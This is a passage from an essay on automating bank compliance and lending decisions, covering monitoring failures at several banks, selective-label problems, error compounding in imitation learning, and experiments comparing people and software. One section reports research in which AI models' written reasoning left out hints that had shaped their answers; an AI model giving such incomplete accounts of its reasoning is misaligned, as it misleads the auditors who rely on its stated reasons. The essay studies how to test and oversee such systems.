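At Metro, the monitoring software took its data from a separate database. New account records carried a date one day after processing, but the program that collected them looked for a date one day before. If a customer opened an account and used it the same day, the program did not collect the account record, and the monitoring software rejected every transaction on that account until the record was updated. The fault affected about 166,000 accounts. The software rejected about 1.35 million transaction records in July 2019, the month Metro fixed the fault, and 438 in August. Metro did not begin comparing the number of records sent with the number received,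 daily and for every record type, until December 2020.

The Commonwealth Bank could have compared its large cash deposits with the reports it sent to AUSTRAC. It had to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more, and it admitted filing 53,506 of these reports late (Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2018). The bank at one stage blamed a coding error in its deposit machines' software, according to iTnews' *CBA agrees to $700m penalty in ATM fraud case*. It had introduced the machines in 2012 but did not assess their money-laundering risk until mid-2015. Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case* reports that the bank filed most of the late reports only after AUSTRAC had drawn attention to them. AUSTRAC and the bank agreed on a A$700 million penalty in 2018, of which the same article attributes A$125 million to late reporting. The rest covered other failures, including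 three years in which the bank did not monitor some 778,000 accounts as its own programme required.

Anyone who looked at the output of Starling's sanctions screening software could have seen the fault. From July 2022 to the end of January 2023, it produced no alerts for the bank's millions of individual customers. Starling kept no figures on alert volumes or trends, so nobody had the information to recognise this as unusual. When the bank corrected the setting and screened 3.5 million customers again in February 2023, the software raised about 48,000 alerts in two weeks.

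Starling also provides a real example of a rule that changed while the software did not. In September 2021 the FCA restricted the bank from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but nobody told the engineers who had to change the software. Over the next two years or so, the bank opened 54,359 accounts in breach of the restriction.

### When people knew

Bank of America, by contrast, had found the problem. Its testers looked at activity just below the level that triggered an alert and found cases that the bank should have reported. They also found that its risk weights, which determine how much each warning sign counts, were wrong. In 2021 the bank recalibrated the weights and on balance lowered them, with the stated aim of "case load reduction". When it finally lowered its alert thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and to need roughly 750 more staff. FinCEN,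 the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury, found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

The OCC had also warned the bank in December 2024, when *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A* (2024) cited its failure to correct a previously reported compliance problem. More than a year later, regulators still found that suspicious activity was not reaching investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026). The OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards FinCEN's $1.2 billion, according to the same article. Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty* reports that the bank admitted wilfully violating the law and said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and put thousands of employees on the work.

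The law firm Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) uses the penalty to illustrate the risks of relying too much on automated monitoring. That seems at best half right. The monitoring did miss suspicious activity, but the testers noticed and management left the settings as they were. The case is better evidence that detecting a problem achieves little unless somebody has both the authority and a reason to act on it.

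In two more American cases from 2026, firms were penalised after failing to fix monitoring systems they knew were faulty. According to the law firm Troutman, a broker-dealer had not repaired its transaction monitoring as a 2018 order required, which left more than 50,000 foreign-currency transfers, worth over $10 billion, unmonitored. That failure was central to a $125 million penalty. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) reports that Bank of America's own brokerage arm paid $7.5 million after leaving a known flaw in its monitoring software uncorrected for years.

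### What supporters of automation can reply

Supporters of automation have two good replies. The first is that the failed controls were mostly simple rule systems. Knight's router followed fixed instructions, Metro's fault was a date mismatch and Starling's was a wrong setting. Nobody had trained any of them to copy an expert's judgement, so they provide no direct evidence of how often a learning system fails or how long its failures last.

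But a learning system would rely on the same data feeds and inherit their faults. Even if it had matched the judgement of Metro's analysts perfectly, it would have missed the same 60 million transactions. Faults in simple rules are also easier for a person to find. An engineer who opens Starling's settings can see that they select only people with British citizenship or residence, whereas a learned model may have no single setting that explains a gap. Newer AI could still help detect faults. An agent instructed to read Metro's rejected records every morning would probably have flagged the large number of them, but someone at Metro would still have had to give it that instruction and act on what it found.

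The second reply is that people had years to find these faults and mostly did not. Metro found its fault by chance in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to another system. Starling took five and a half years to find its own. In March 2021 the FCA told Starling that in practice the bank screened customers only against sanctioned people with known links to Britain, and had given little justification for accepting the risk. The bank traced the cause to a wrong setting almost two years later.

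The FCA's account of Metro is the most instructive, because some people did notice. IT staff saw before the 2016 launch that rejected records could become a problem. In January 2018 a senior committee agreed to look into them, but somebody then removed the decision from the minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated". Without that entry, the committee had nothing to remind it to ask for the evidence it wanted, and the matter did not appear in its papers again for well over a year.

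An internal report that April warned that a record might "fail silently" on its way to the monitoring software. It put the share of customers outside monitoring at 0.48%, but the share of March 2018 transactions outside monitoring at 10.8%. The transaction figure was too high because it included the bank's internal transfers, which did not need the same monitoring. A manager who saw only the customer figure could reasonably have decided the problem was minor. Metro could not later establish who had been responsible before 2020 for making sure the data were complete.

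Metro's clean-up also went wrong. When the bank reviewed the missed transactions, a coding error left out more than 1,400 customers and 4,000 alerts until an audit found them. The full review led to 153 new reports to the authorities. Metro had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the same review, so its other checks had caught much of what the software missed. The damage was real, but probably smaller than the £51 billion of unmonitored transactions suggests.

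Enforcement cases are also a biased sample, so they can't show how often people catch faults. If an analyst notices that the alert queue is half its usual length and the bank repairs the feed within hours, no regulator writes it up. The cases do show that a control can fail for years while the people who work with its output do their jobs normally, as one would expect if deciding and detecting faults are separate tasks.

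### A person for every consequential case

People who hold this view disagree about what it requires. Some want a human in the loop, meaning that a person decides each consequential case. Stephen Hsu of Pacific Western and Hans-Georg Beyer of Commerzbank lean this way.

This arrangement lets a credit officer refuse a loan before the money leaves the bank, and the file records who made the decision. People who handle cases also come across oddities that no report would have covered, such as a company that has changed its auditor twice in a year. At Metro, the staff who worked most closely with the rejected records saw the danger well before their managers did.

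However, reviewers see only the cases they are sent. Metro's analysts could have judged every alert perfectly without learning that any transactions were missing. Reviewing each case can catch wrong decisions, but it protects against a broken process only when the fault happens to leave a trace in the files. Reviewers may also miss errors in the cases they do see, a question that separate experiments have examined.

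The cost of review can also weaken detection. Starling's review of nearly 4 million past payments produced 795,712 alerts. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 130,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 80 people. Bank of America estimated that lower alert thresholds would require 750 more staff. If every alert needs a person, each extra alert costs money, so a bank has a reason to set its software to raise fewer of them.

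Hsu and Beyer could answer that they mean only the consequential cases. That answer works for corporate loans, which are few enough that everyone can see which ones are large. In alert handling, something, usually software, has to pick out the consequential cases before a person looks at them. Bank of America's alert thresholds did this.

### People who answer for the whole process

Others think people should be responsible for the process as a whole and rely on testing, monitoring and limits. Support for this view has grown with AI agents, which can take more steps than anyone could approve one by one. At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, participants from insurers, British-focused banks and the largest international banks said that the rise of agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails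 around the outcomes of whole AI systems.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the same debate. The consortium brings together the Bank, the FCA and people from banks, technology companies and universities. In February 2026, members discussed whether a human in the loop is sufficient as systems become more complex. Some expected the arrangement to come under strain as firms move agents from the back office into dealings with the market. One member thought errors might become so numerous and varied that they would be hard to detect, and that firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. Another group proposed that some high-risk uses have circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a preset limit. However, members also worried that switching off one system could hold up payments elsewhere.

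Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before they had the technology. For example, a head of payments has always been responsible for whether payments arrive, without having to check each one.

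Most people at the roundtables and in the consortium work for firms that would save money if fewer decisions needed a person, and the consortium's minutes do not represent the Bank's policy. The regulators would not make these savings, so their doubts carry more weight.

Starling's case shows what monitoring the components could achieve. Once a month, a tester could add a fictional customer with the name and details of a sanctioned person, picked at random from the list, and check for an alert. The software ignored 3,049 of the 3,088 people on the list, so a single test would have had an almost 99% chance of exposing the fault. The tester wouldn't need to know how the software works, and the test would be just as useful for a learned model. In 2023 Starling introduced automated daily checks on its compliance with the FCA's restriction on new accounts. The number of accounts it opened in breach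 then fell sharply, though its first month without any was April 2024.

The main difficulty is that the failed firms already had people who answered for the whole process, at least on paper. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate on its market controls in March 2012, five months before the disaster, with supporting certificates from eight senior employees. The reviews behind it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody had considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

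At Starling, several senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for complying with the FCA's restriction. A bank that stops checking individual cases can end up in the same position, with a responsible executive who receives a monthly report but nobody who would notice what it omits. Supporters of this approach can fairly say that these firms organised responsibility badly, and that a named owner with daily counts and planted test cases would have done better. But Knight's managers had not thought of the fault that occurred there, and tests and limits cover only the faults that somebody has thought of.

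Aggregate checks also do little for a customer whom the system treats wrongly. Wells Fargo has acknowledged that a calculation error in its software led it to turn down struggling mortgage borrowers who qualified for easier terms, and that some of them lost their homes. Wrongful refusals seldom show in a bank's figures, because a borrower who should have received help looks much like one who did not qualify. A person who reads the file might notice the error, but only if they recalculate the borrower's position instead of accepting the software's result.

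Banks that buy their AI from outside suppliers may not be running the system they tested. Consortium members said that firms may have little control over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice, and limited ability to see how the models perform afterwards. Members also pointed out that shared dependencies can make systems at several banks fail together, even when the banks use different models. A risk manager who compares one bank's figures with its competitors' might then see nothing unusual.

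## What the record of past decisions leaves out

The audit trail leaves out some of the judgement behind past decisions, and more records of the same kind don't fill the gaps. This weakens the case for automation, which depends on a good enough model being able to extract that judgement from the records. Banks can narrow most of the gaps by other means, at a cost.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a small loan. The bank approves 7,000 of them, and 350 of those default, a rate of 5%. The bank's records don't show how many of the other 3,000 would have repaid. The default rate for all applicants could therefore have been anywhere from 3.5%, if all 3,000 had repaid, to 33.5%, if none had.

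Outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. It affects testing as much as training. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. If a new scorecard refuses the same people as the last one, the bank never learns whether those refusals were right.

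The online lender Monedo approved 39,579 small loans in Spain in the normal way, and 39% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row. It also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those went bad. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used these loans in *Fighting Sampling Bias* to test ways of correcting a scorecard. Three of the researchers worked for Monedo at the time.

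The random group included some people Monedo would have approved anyway. The lender normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that roughly 73% to 84% of the loans it refused would have gone bad. So perhaps one in five refusals was wrong, and Monedo couldn't tell which from its ordinary records.

One remedy is reject inference, estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid and adding those guesses to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues trained a scorecard with each of several methods and tested each one on the random loans. The last column shows the average share of bad loans when a lender accepts the 20% to 40% of applicants that the scorecard ranks safest.

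| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Label each one good or bad by the old scorecard's prediction | 24.6% |
| Use the old scorecard's predictions but assume more defaults (parcelling) | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones | 23.5% |
| Label only selected cases with the clearest predictions (the researchers' own method) | 22.1% |

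Most of these methods helped little or did harm, because a guess based on the old scorecard adds no new facts about refused applicants. Reweighting has a similar limit, because some types of applicant never got a loan, so the data has no borrowers of those types to give more weight to.

Correcting the evaluation helped more than changing the training method. The researchers gave refused applicants provisional outcomes drawn from existing risk scores, repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. This cut the typical error in forecasting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimated that better evaluation could add up to 5.7 percentage points to the return on each dollar lent, compared with 2.1 for their best training method. These estimates rest on assumed interest rates and losses, but they suggest that a lender gains more from measuring its scorecard's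 performance accurately than from trying to improve the scorecard with guesses.

If a bank approves some refused applicants at random, it can see how many of them repay. If the bank in the example lends to 150 of the 3,000 and 45 default, it can estimate that 30% of the 3,000 would default, give or take about 7 percentage points. The rate for all applicants then lies between about 10% and 15%, a far narrower range than before. At an assumed loss of £2,000 per default, the experiment costs £90,000, less the interest from those who repay. Halving the margin of error would take 600 loans. The results may take two years, and 45 people end up with debts they can't pay. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* weighs these drawbacks against the value of what the lender learns. In its simplest case, where all applicants look alike, the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes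 come in.

A bank can also learn from differences between its underwriters, without approving extra applicants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) calls its version of this method "contraction". Suppose two underwriters each receive 1,000 applications at random. The strict one approves 700, of which 35 default. The lenient one approves 800, of which 56 default. The model ranks the lenient underwriter's 800 loans by risk and rejects the riskiest 100. If 28 of the 56 defaults are among those 100, the remaining 700 loans have 28 defaults. The model's default rate is then 4%, compared with 5% for the strict underwriter at the same approval rate.

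Every loan in that comparison has a known outcome. Random assignment also means the two groups should be alike even in things the underwriters noticed but didn't record. But the model's results partly reflect the lenient underwriter's decision to screen out the first 200 people, and nobody learns how those 200 would have done. The method also can't help a bank whose software applies one cut-off to everybody. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives such comparisons a firmer statistical basis by treating the assignment of cases as a natural experiment.

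The best-known results come from bail decisions in the United States. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime while free. Economists dealt with this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In their simulation, letting an algorithm choose whom to release could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These are the most favourable figures, but they are good evidence that an algorithm can still learn from past decisions when some outcomes are missing. However, this algorithm learned from what released defendants went on to do rather than by imitating judges.

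### Knowledge that stays out of the file

Monedo's approvals were fully automatic, so its files held nearly everything that had influenced a decision, unlike a corporate loan officer's files. In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2019) define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and independent of how it was collected. Soft information depends on who collected it and how. *Soft Information Production in SME Lending* (2019) gives the examples of management quality and employee morale, which a loan officer can't document unambiguously in a report to superiors.

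Soft information, meaning facts that aren't numerical, makes up most of the second term in the lens model equation, and some of it is valuable. When loan officers at one bank used their discretion to raise the credit scores of unlisted mid-sized firms, those firms were less likely to default. But soft information can also mislead. *Making Sense of Soft Information Interpretation* cites research in which people's biases interfere with how they interpret it.

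Loan officers can make the problem worse when they write their reasons for an auditor. Suppose an officer hears over lunch that the owner's daughter, who was going to take over the company, has moved abroad. He decides against a larger loan. An auditor might question a refusal based on a lunch conversation, so he writes "weak outlook for the sector", which is also true. A model trained on the file learns to rate the sector as riskier, and a language model learns to write that reason convincingly.

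Unrecorded knowledge also makes it hard to tell whether a model would do better than the people it replaces. If officers refused the riskiest firms because of things they had heard, the approved firms will tend to be safer than refused firms with the same accounts. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, and calculates upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data can only partly determine how good an algorithm is when the decision-maker saw more than the record shows. If a bank can establish only that its model's error rate is between 4% and 11%, and its officers' rate is 7%, it can't tell which is more accurate.

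Banks could fill these gaps by having officers write down more. This is more worthwhile now that language models can process call notes that scorecards could not use. But writing notes takes up officers' time, and an officer who earns a bonus on new loans has a reason to describe every owner as impressive. Clients may also say less if they know the bank is recording the conversation.

### Faults that the record passes on

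Some recorded decisions involved no judgement. An analyst with forty alerts left on a Friday afternoon may close a few without reading them. A model trained to imitate past decisions averages out random mistakes, but these don't cancel out because they all lean towards closing the alert.

Suppose analysts who read the file would escalate 60% of a certain kind of alert. If they close 30% of such alerts unread, the escalation rate in the archive will be only 0.7 × 60% = 42%. A system trained on that archive to always pick the more likely decision will close every alert of this kind, although analysts who read the file would escalate most of them. Developers can drop verdicts that took eight seconds, but they will also lose some easy cases that an experienced analyst really did settle that quickly. Having a second analyst decide a sample again is more reliable but costs more.

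Discrimination can enter the record in a similar way. Imagine two districts where 2% of customers launder money. Analysts distrust the first district, so they catch 80% of its launderers but only 40% in the second. The recorded laundering rates are then 1.6% and 0.8%. A model without the customer's district treats the two alike, which is correct. Adding the district makes the model fit the record better but predict actual laundering less accurately. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that developers should give a risk model all the data they have.

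Experts can agree and still be wrong. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) proposed using expert agreement to fill in missing outcomes. If experts consistently reject a type of case, the method assumes the outcome would have been bad. That is sensible when the experts are right, but if every underwriter in a bank distrusts the same district out of prejudice, the method adds that prejudice to the data. The researchers also suggest using the method to check whether a model is likely to discriminate systematically.

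Developers can search for another model that is just as accurate but treats groups more equally, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* does. If such a model exists, a bank will struggle to argue that it needs the less equal one. The search requires data on each customer's group, which a bank may not have.

### When the meaning of the data changes

The pandemic produced an unusually clear case of drift. The CARES Act, an American law passed in March 2020, required lenders that let borrowers postpone payments to keep reporting a loan as up to date if it had been up to date before. Average credit scores in the United States rose that year, although unemployment had reached its highest level since the 1930s. The entry "no missed payments" looked the same as before, but it could now describe somebody who had lost their job and paid nothing since April.

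Retraining is the standard remedy, but it is slow because consumer loans can take up to two years to go bad. A model trained on outcomes from 2020 would also have been unreliable once the relief ended. In the meantime, a lender can use judgement to tighten its cut-offs, but it will refuse some people who would have repaid and never learn which ones. An underwriter who had read about the law would have known not to trust the scores, but the records of past loans were little help to anyone in predicting who would default.

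### Errors over many steps

An AI agent's choices depend on the ones it made before. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how much loss this can cause when a system imitates an expert. Suppose the system makes the wrong choice with probability e in situations the expert would have reached, and each wrong step adds at most one unit of loss. Over T separate decisions, the expected loss is at most eT. Over T linked steps, it can grow to about eT², a result that *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) restates. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the expected loss is at most 0.2 units if the decisions are separate but can reach about 4 units if they are linked.

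The expected loss can grow with the square of the number of steps because the system may be unable to recover from a mistake, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains. Once a small mistake has taken it outside the expert's record, it is more likely to make others, according to *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), and these lead to still less familiar situations. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file at step 3 of a 20-step task can do the remaining 17 steps competently, but for the wrong customer. If each step carries a 1% chance of an error the system cannot recover from, the expected loss is 0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2.1 units, about ten times the figure for separate decisions.

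How much compounding matters depends on what the agent does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more general form of the limit, R × T × e, where R is the most the whole sequence can lose, T is the number of steps and e is the error rate. Suppose the error rate is 1%. If an agent makes 20 linked payments and can lose one unit on each, R is 20 and the limit is 4. If it takes 20 steps to investigate one alert and only the verdict counts, R is 1 and the limit is 0.2. Compounding is therefore a greater danger for agents that move money than for agents that investigate. Even so, the investigating agent's risk of a wrong verdict could be as high as 20%, far above its 1% error rate.

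Overrides can supply examples of unfamiliar situations, but they don't always solve the problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, the limit on error still grows with the square of the number of steps, even if the system can ask the expert what to do at any point. The proof uses a task constructed so that mistakes are very hard to recover from. Banks can choose tasks where recovery is easier, and they can add checks. If a person reviews the agent's work and corrects its course after every five steps of a 20-step task, the limit falls from 0.01 × 20² = 4 units to 4 × 0.01 × 5² = 1. The bank then pays for four reviews per task and relies on the reviewer to notice what went wrong.

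### Training on the system's own decisions

Once a system makes the decisions, it also produces the records used for the next system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this cycle in lending and similar decisions. The lender uses a model, sees outcomes only for applicants who score above the cut-off, and judges the next model by those outcomes. Applicants may also change their behaviour. If the model favours people with savings, some will borrow from relatives to raise their balance for a month.

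An imitation system can become more confident through this cycle without learning anything. Suppose analysts close 92% of one kind of alert, and the bank lets the system close any alert when it puts the probability of "close" above 90%. The system will then close all alerts of this kind. After a year, half the records might be its own, and a model trained on the whole archive would put the probability at 96%. If a manager then raised the threshold to 95%, the system would still close all of these alerts.

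If a bank records who made each decision, developers can exclude the system's verdicts and retrain it on the random sample of alerts that still goes to analysts. The analysts must not see the system's answer first, or their verdicts will partly copy it. For a bank with 100,000 alerts a year, a 2% sample is 2,000 alerts, which at ten minutes each would take only about a fifth of one analyst's year. But if the system wrongly closes one alert in a thousand, the sample will contain only about two such cases, and the analyst may miss them.

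### Whether an AI system's reasons can serve as a record

A language model can write a reason for every decision, at greater length than an analyst would. Newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning would give banks a better audit trail than they have ever had if it showed what produced the answer.

Tests so far suggest that an AI model's written reasoning often leaves out what led to its answer. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put hints to the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. The hint appeared in the reasoning of Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only 25% of the time on average, and in that of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning was a plausible argument for the answer that left out the hint. Both models are old by now and the questions were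 not about banking, so the percentages may not apply to a current system, but the results show that a bank can't assume a model's stated reasons are complete.

A bank could run a similar test on its own alerts, for example by adding a note to a file saying that a senior investigator thinks the customer is harmless. If the system then switches from "escalate" to "close" but still gives the café's takings as its reason, it has left out the note that changed its decision. Torres and colleagues' check with altered files works on the same principle. Passing such a test shows only that the stated reasons can be trusted for the kinds of influence tested.

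The loan officer who wrote "weak outlook for the sector" would fail too, so people share this weakness with machines. With software, however, a bank has another way to find out what mattered. It can log the documents an agent opened, the tools it used and the results it got, without relying on the agent's own account. An auditor can then rerun the same case a hundred times with one fact changed, which would be impractical with a human analyst. For this, the auditor needs the exact version of the model that made the decision, which an outside supplier may have withdrawn by then.

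## Whether people, machines or the two together decide better

An auditor can learn why a system makes its decisions by rerunning cases, but finding out whether those decisions are good requires having people and software decide similar cases, then comparing the outcomes once they are known. The best such tests come from lending, where decisions are frequent and most bad loans show up within a few years.

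### Car loans assigned at random

In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced software that made lending decisions without an underwriter. The lender randomly assigned each application to either the software or an underwriter. It assigned about two million applications this way, and some 140,000 became loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares how the software's loans and the underwriters' loans turned out.

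The software did better than the underwriters. Its loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, and about 22% defaulted, compared with about 23.5%. The 2025 version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly steady. This casts some doubt on the usual way of handling small loans, in which software decides the clear cases and an underwriter decides the difficult ones.

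Part of the gap in profit came from the software charging 0.44 percentage points more interest. On a six-year loan that the borrower repays steadily, the extra interest adds up to roughly 1.4% of the amount borrowed, which might explain as much as half of the gap. The higher rate can't explain the lower default rate, because it makes a loan harder to repay.

The underwriters' pay probably explains some of the rest. Indarte (2021), in a discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. The lender demanded a higher rate from risky borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. The underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that line, where they could still offer a competitive rate and win the contract. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the line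 was 8 percentage points lower when the software had made the decision than when an underwriter had.

Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If they are, the underwriters may have done poorly on them more because of bad incentives than limited ability, and the lender could have achieved some of the same gain by changing how it paid them. But banks do pay loan staff for volume, so a comparison with perfectly motivated underwriters would not tell a bank much about its own staff.

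The data also omit applicants who never got a loan. Random assignment should have given both sides similar applications, but without the rejected ones nobody can check that it did or count the good borrowers each side turned away. The profit figures are per loan, so the software's advantage in total profit would be smaller if its higher rates lost customers to other lenders.

### The same market in a crisis

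The random assignment took place in calm years. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines what happened to automated car lending when the pandemic began.

Nobody assigned these loans at random, so Khoei used the fact that some lenders automate many more of their decisions above a certain credit score. Borrowers just above that score are much like those just below it, but software is more likely to have decided their applications. Before the pandemic, loans around these scores had similar default rates whether software or underwriters made the decision. That fits the earlier experiment, because these scores were fairly high and the software's advantage in that experiment came from weaker borrowers. After the pandemic began, the automated loans defaulted more often than the underwriters' loans.

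The underwriters seem to have become more careful. Compared with the automated loans, theirs became smaller and shorter and covered less of the car's value. Khoei suggests that they gave less weight to credit scores inflated by payment relief, and that they anticipated layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. This is plausible, but the loan data show only the terms the underwriters offered, not their reasons. Interest rates on the automated loans also rose, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

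Khoei then compared lenders that automated every decision with lenders that used both software and people. Results at the fully automated lenders got worse relative to the others, mainly among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores and large loans relative to the car's value. The software had done best with much the same kind of borrowers in the random experiment. So a bank can't simply assign risky borrowers permanently to either software or people. The software's advantage with them seems to last as long as new borrowers behave like old ones.

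This is a single unpublished paper without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment. It also doesn't test the alternative of keeping the software and having managers tighten its cut-offs as soon as conditions change. Lenders knew about the pandemic in March 2020, and changing a cut-off takes less time than hiring underwriters. The lenders that used both methods did send more applications to people, but only slightly more, because their underwriters had little spare time and new ones were hard to recruit. A bank that plans to rely on human judgement in a crisis therefore needs to hire the underwriters beforehand.

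### Letting lenders change the machine's answer

People can also correct the software instead of competing with it. The value of these corrections is hard to measure just by observing lenders, because those that allow more discretion also tend to hire, train and pay their staff differently. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, avoided this problem by running an experiment on 428 firms that lend to other businesses by selling them goods on credit.

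All the firms subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to score their customers and recommend a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, about half of the firms, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it when they had information about the customer that the model lacked. None of the firms knew they were in an experiment.

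Firms with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations than the others. They shifted credit towards customers with weaker scores without lending more overall. Late payments fell by 13% more than at the firms without the slider, whereas arbitrary shifts should have raised them. This suggests that the lenders had recognised sound customers whom the model underrated.

All of the measurable improvement came from private companies without a Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account, about which the public knew very little. For listed companies and private ones that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already captured much of what could be known about these companies. If they are right, human discretion will lose value as models use more kinds of information, and models have improved a good deal since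 2018.

The slider made payment worse among customers that several lenders were competing for. The lenders may have accepted this deliberately, since orders grew far more at firms with the slider. A supplier can reasonably tolerate a customer who pays late but buys a lot. In a bank, the relationship manager who wins the client and the risk officer who answers for the loan would see that trade-off differently, and an override by the relationship manager deserves more suspicion.

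The experiment has clear limits. Firms without the slider could often depart from the recommendation anyway, with or without a manager's approval, so it compared more discretion with less rather than people with a machine. A bill only one day late counted as a default. The researchers followed the results for only two months and did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board, although the main result, that customers did better by overruling the firm's model, does not favour the firm.

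### Telling a good override from a bad one

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied an online lender to small businesses whose loan officers saw an AI model's recommendation before making the final decision. The officers added more to profit when they used soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. For example, an officer might have good reason to overrule the model after learning that a borrower's family will help with repayments, but might also overrule it without good reason to earn a bonus.

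Banks may also get better decisions by encouraging staff to question an AI's advice instead of accepting it automatically. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when their lender encouraged this. The article comes from Lu's own university, so the finding needs supporting evidence from other lenders.

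A bank can test its overrides if it records the model's original output. Suppose the model refuses 500 applicants and gives each a 12% chance of default, but officers approve them all. If the model is well calibrated and the officers know nothing useful, about 60 will default. If only 30 do, the officers had information that the model lacked. If 80 do, their reasons for approving led them to riskier applicants. The test works only for approvals, because the bank cannot observe whether refused applicants would have defaulted.

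### Why adding a person can make things worse

Outside lending, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average effect as a Hedges' g of −0.23. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, so the combinations did modestly worse than the better of the person or machine alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from a combination would beat one from the better party about 44% of the time. A pair can do better than the person and still do worse than the machine, so the site is wrong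 to describe the result as "worse than either working alone". A bank that now relies on a person alone would gain from such a pair.

Involving people improved results mainly when they were better at the task than the AI, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school. Combining people and AI also worked better on tasks that involved creating content. When the AI was better, leaving the final decision to people made the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and giving a person the final say lowered accuracy.

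Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 alerts and an analyst on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then divide up the alerts like this:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

The analyst and the system disagree on 26 alerts, and the system is right on 18 of those. An analyst who overrides it at random in half of the disagreements will, on average, correct 4 mistakes and introduce 9, lowering the score from 90 to 85. To improve on the system, the analyst must be right in more than half of the overrides, although the system is right in more than two thirds of the disagreements. The analyst therefore needs some way to tell when the system is likely to be wrong. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment had one because they dealt with the customers directly, but an analyst who reads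 the same file as the system usually doesn't.

The average also covers very different tasks, few of which resembled banking. Participants in a typical laboratory experiment have done the task for only an hour and lose nothing by getting it wrong. A credit officer with twenty years' experience might do better, although experience did little to reduce disagreement in the firms that Kahneman and his colleagues audited.

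### What the older systems can't show about language models

All this evidence is old by the standards of AI. The car lender's software dates from 2013 and Credit2B's neural network from 2017. The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared by June 2023, so none of them used the language models that banks are now adopting.

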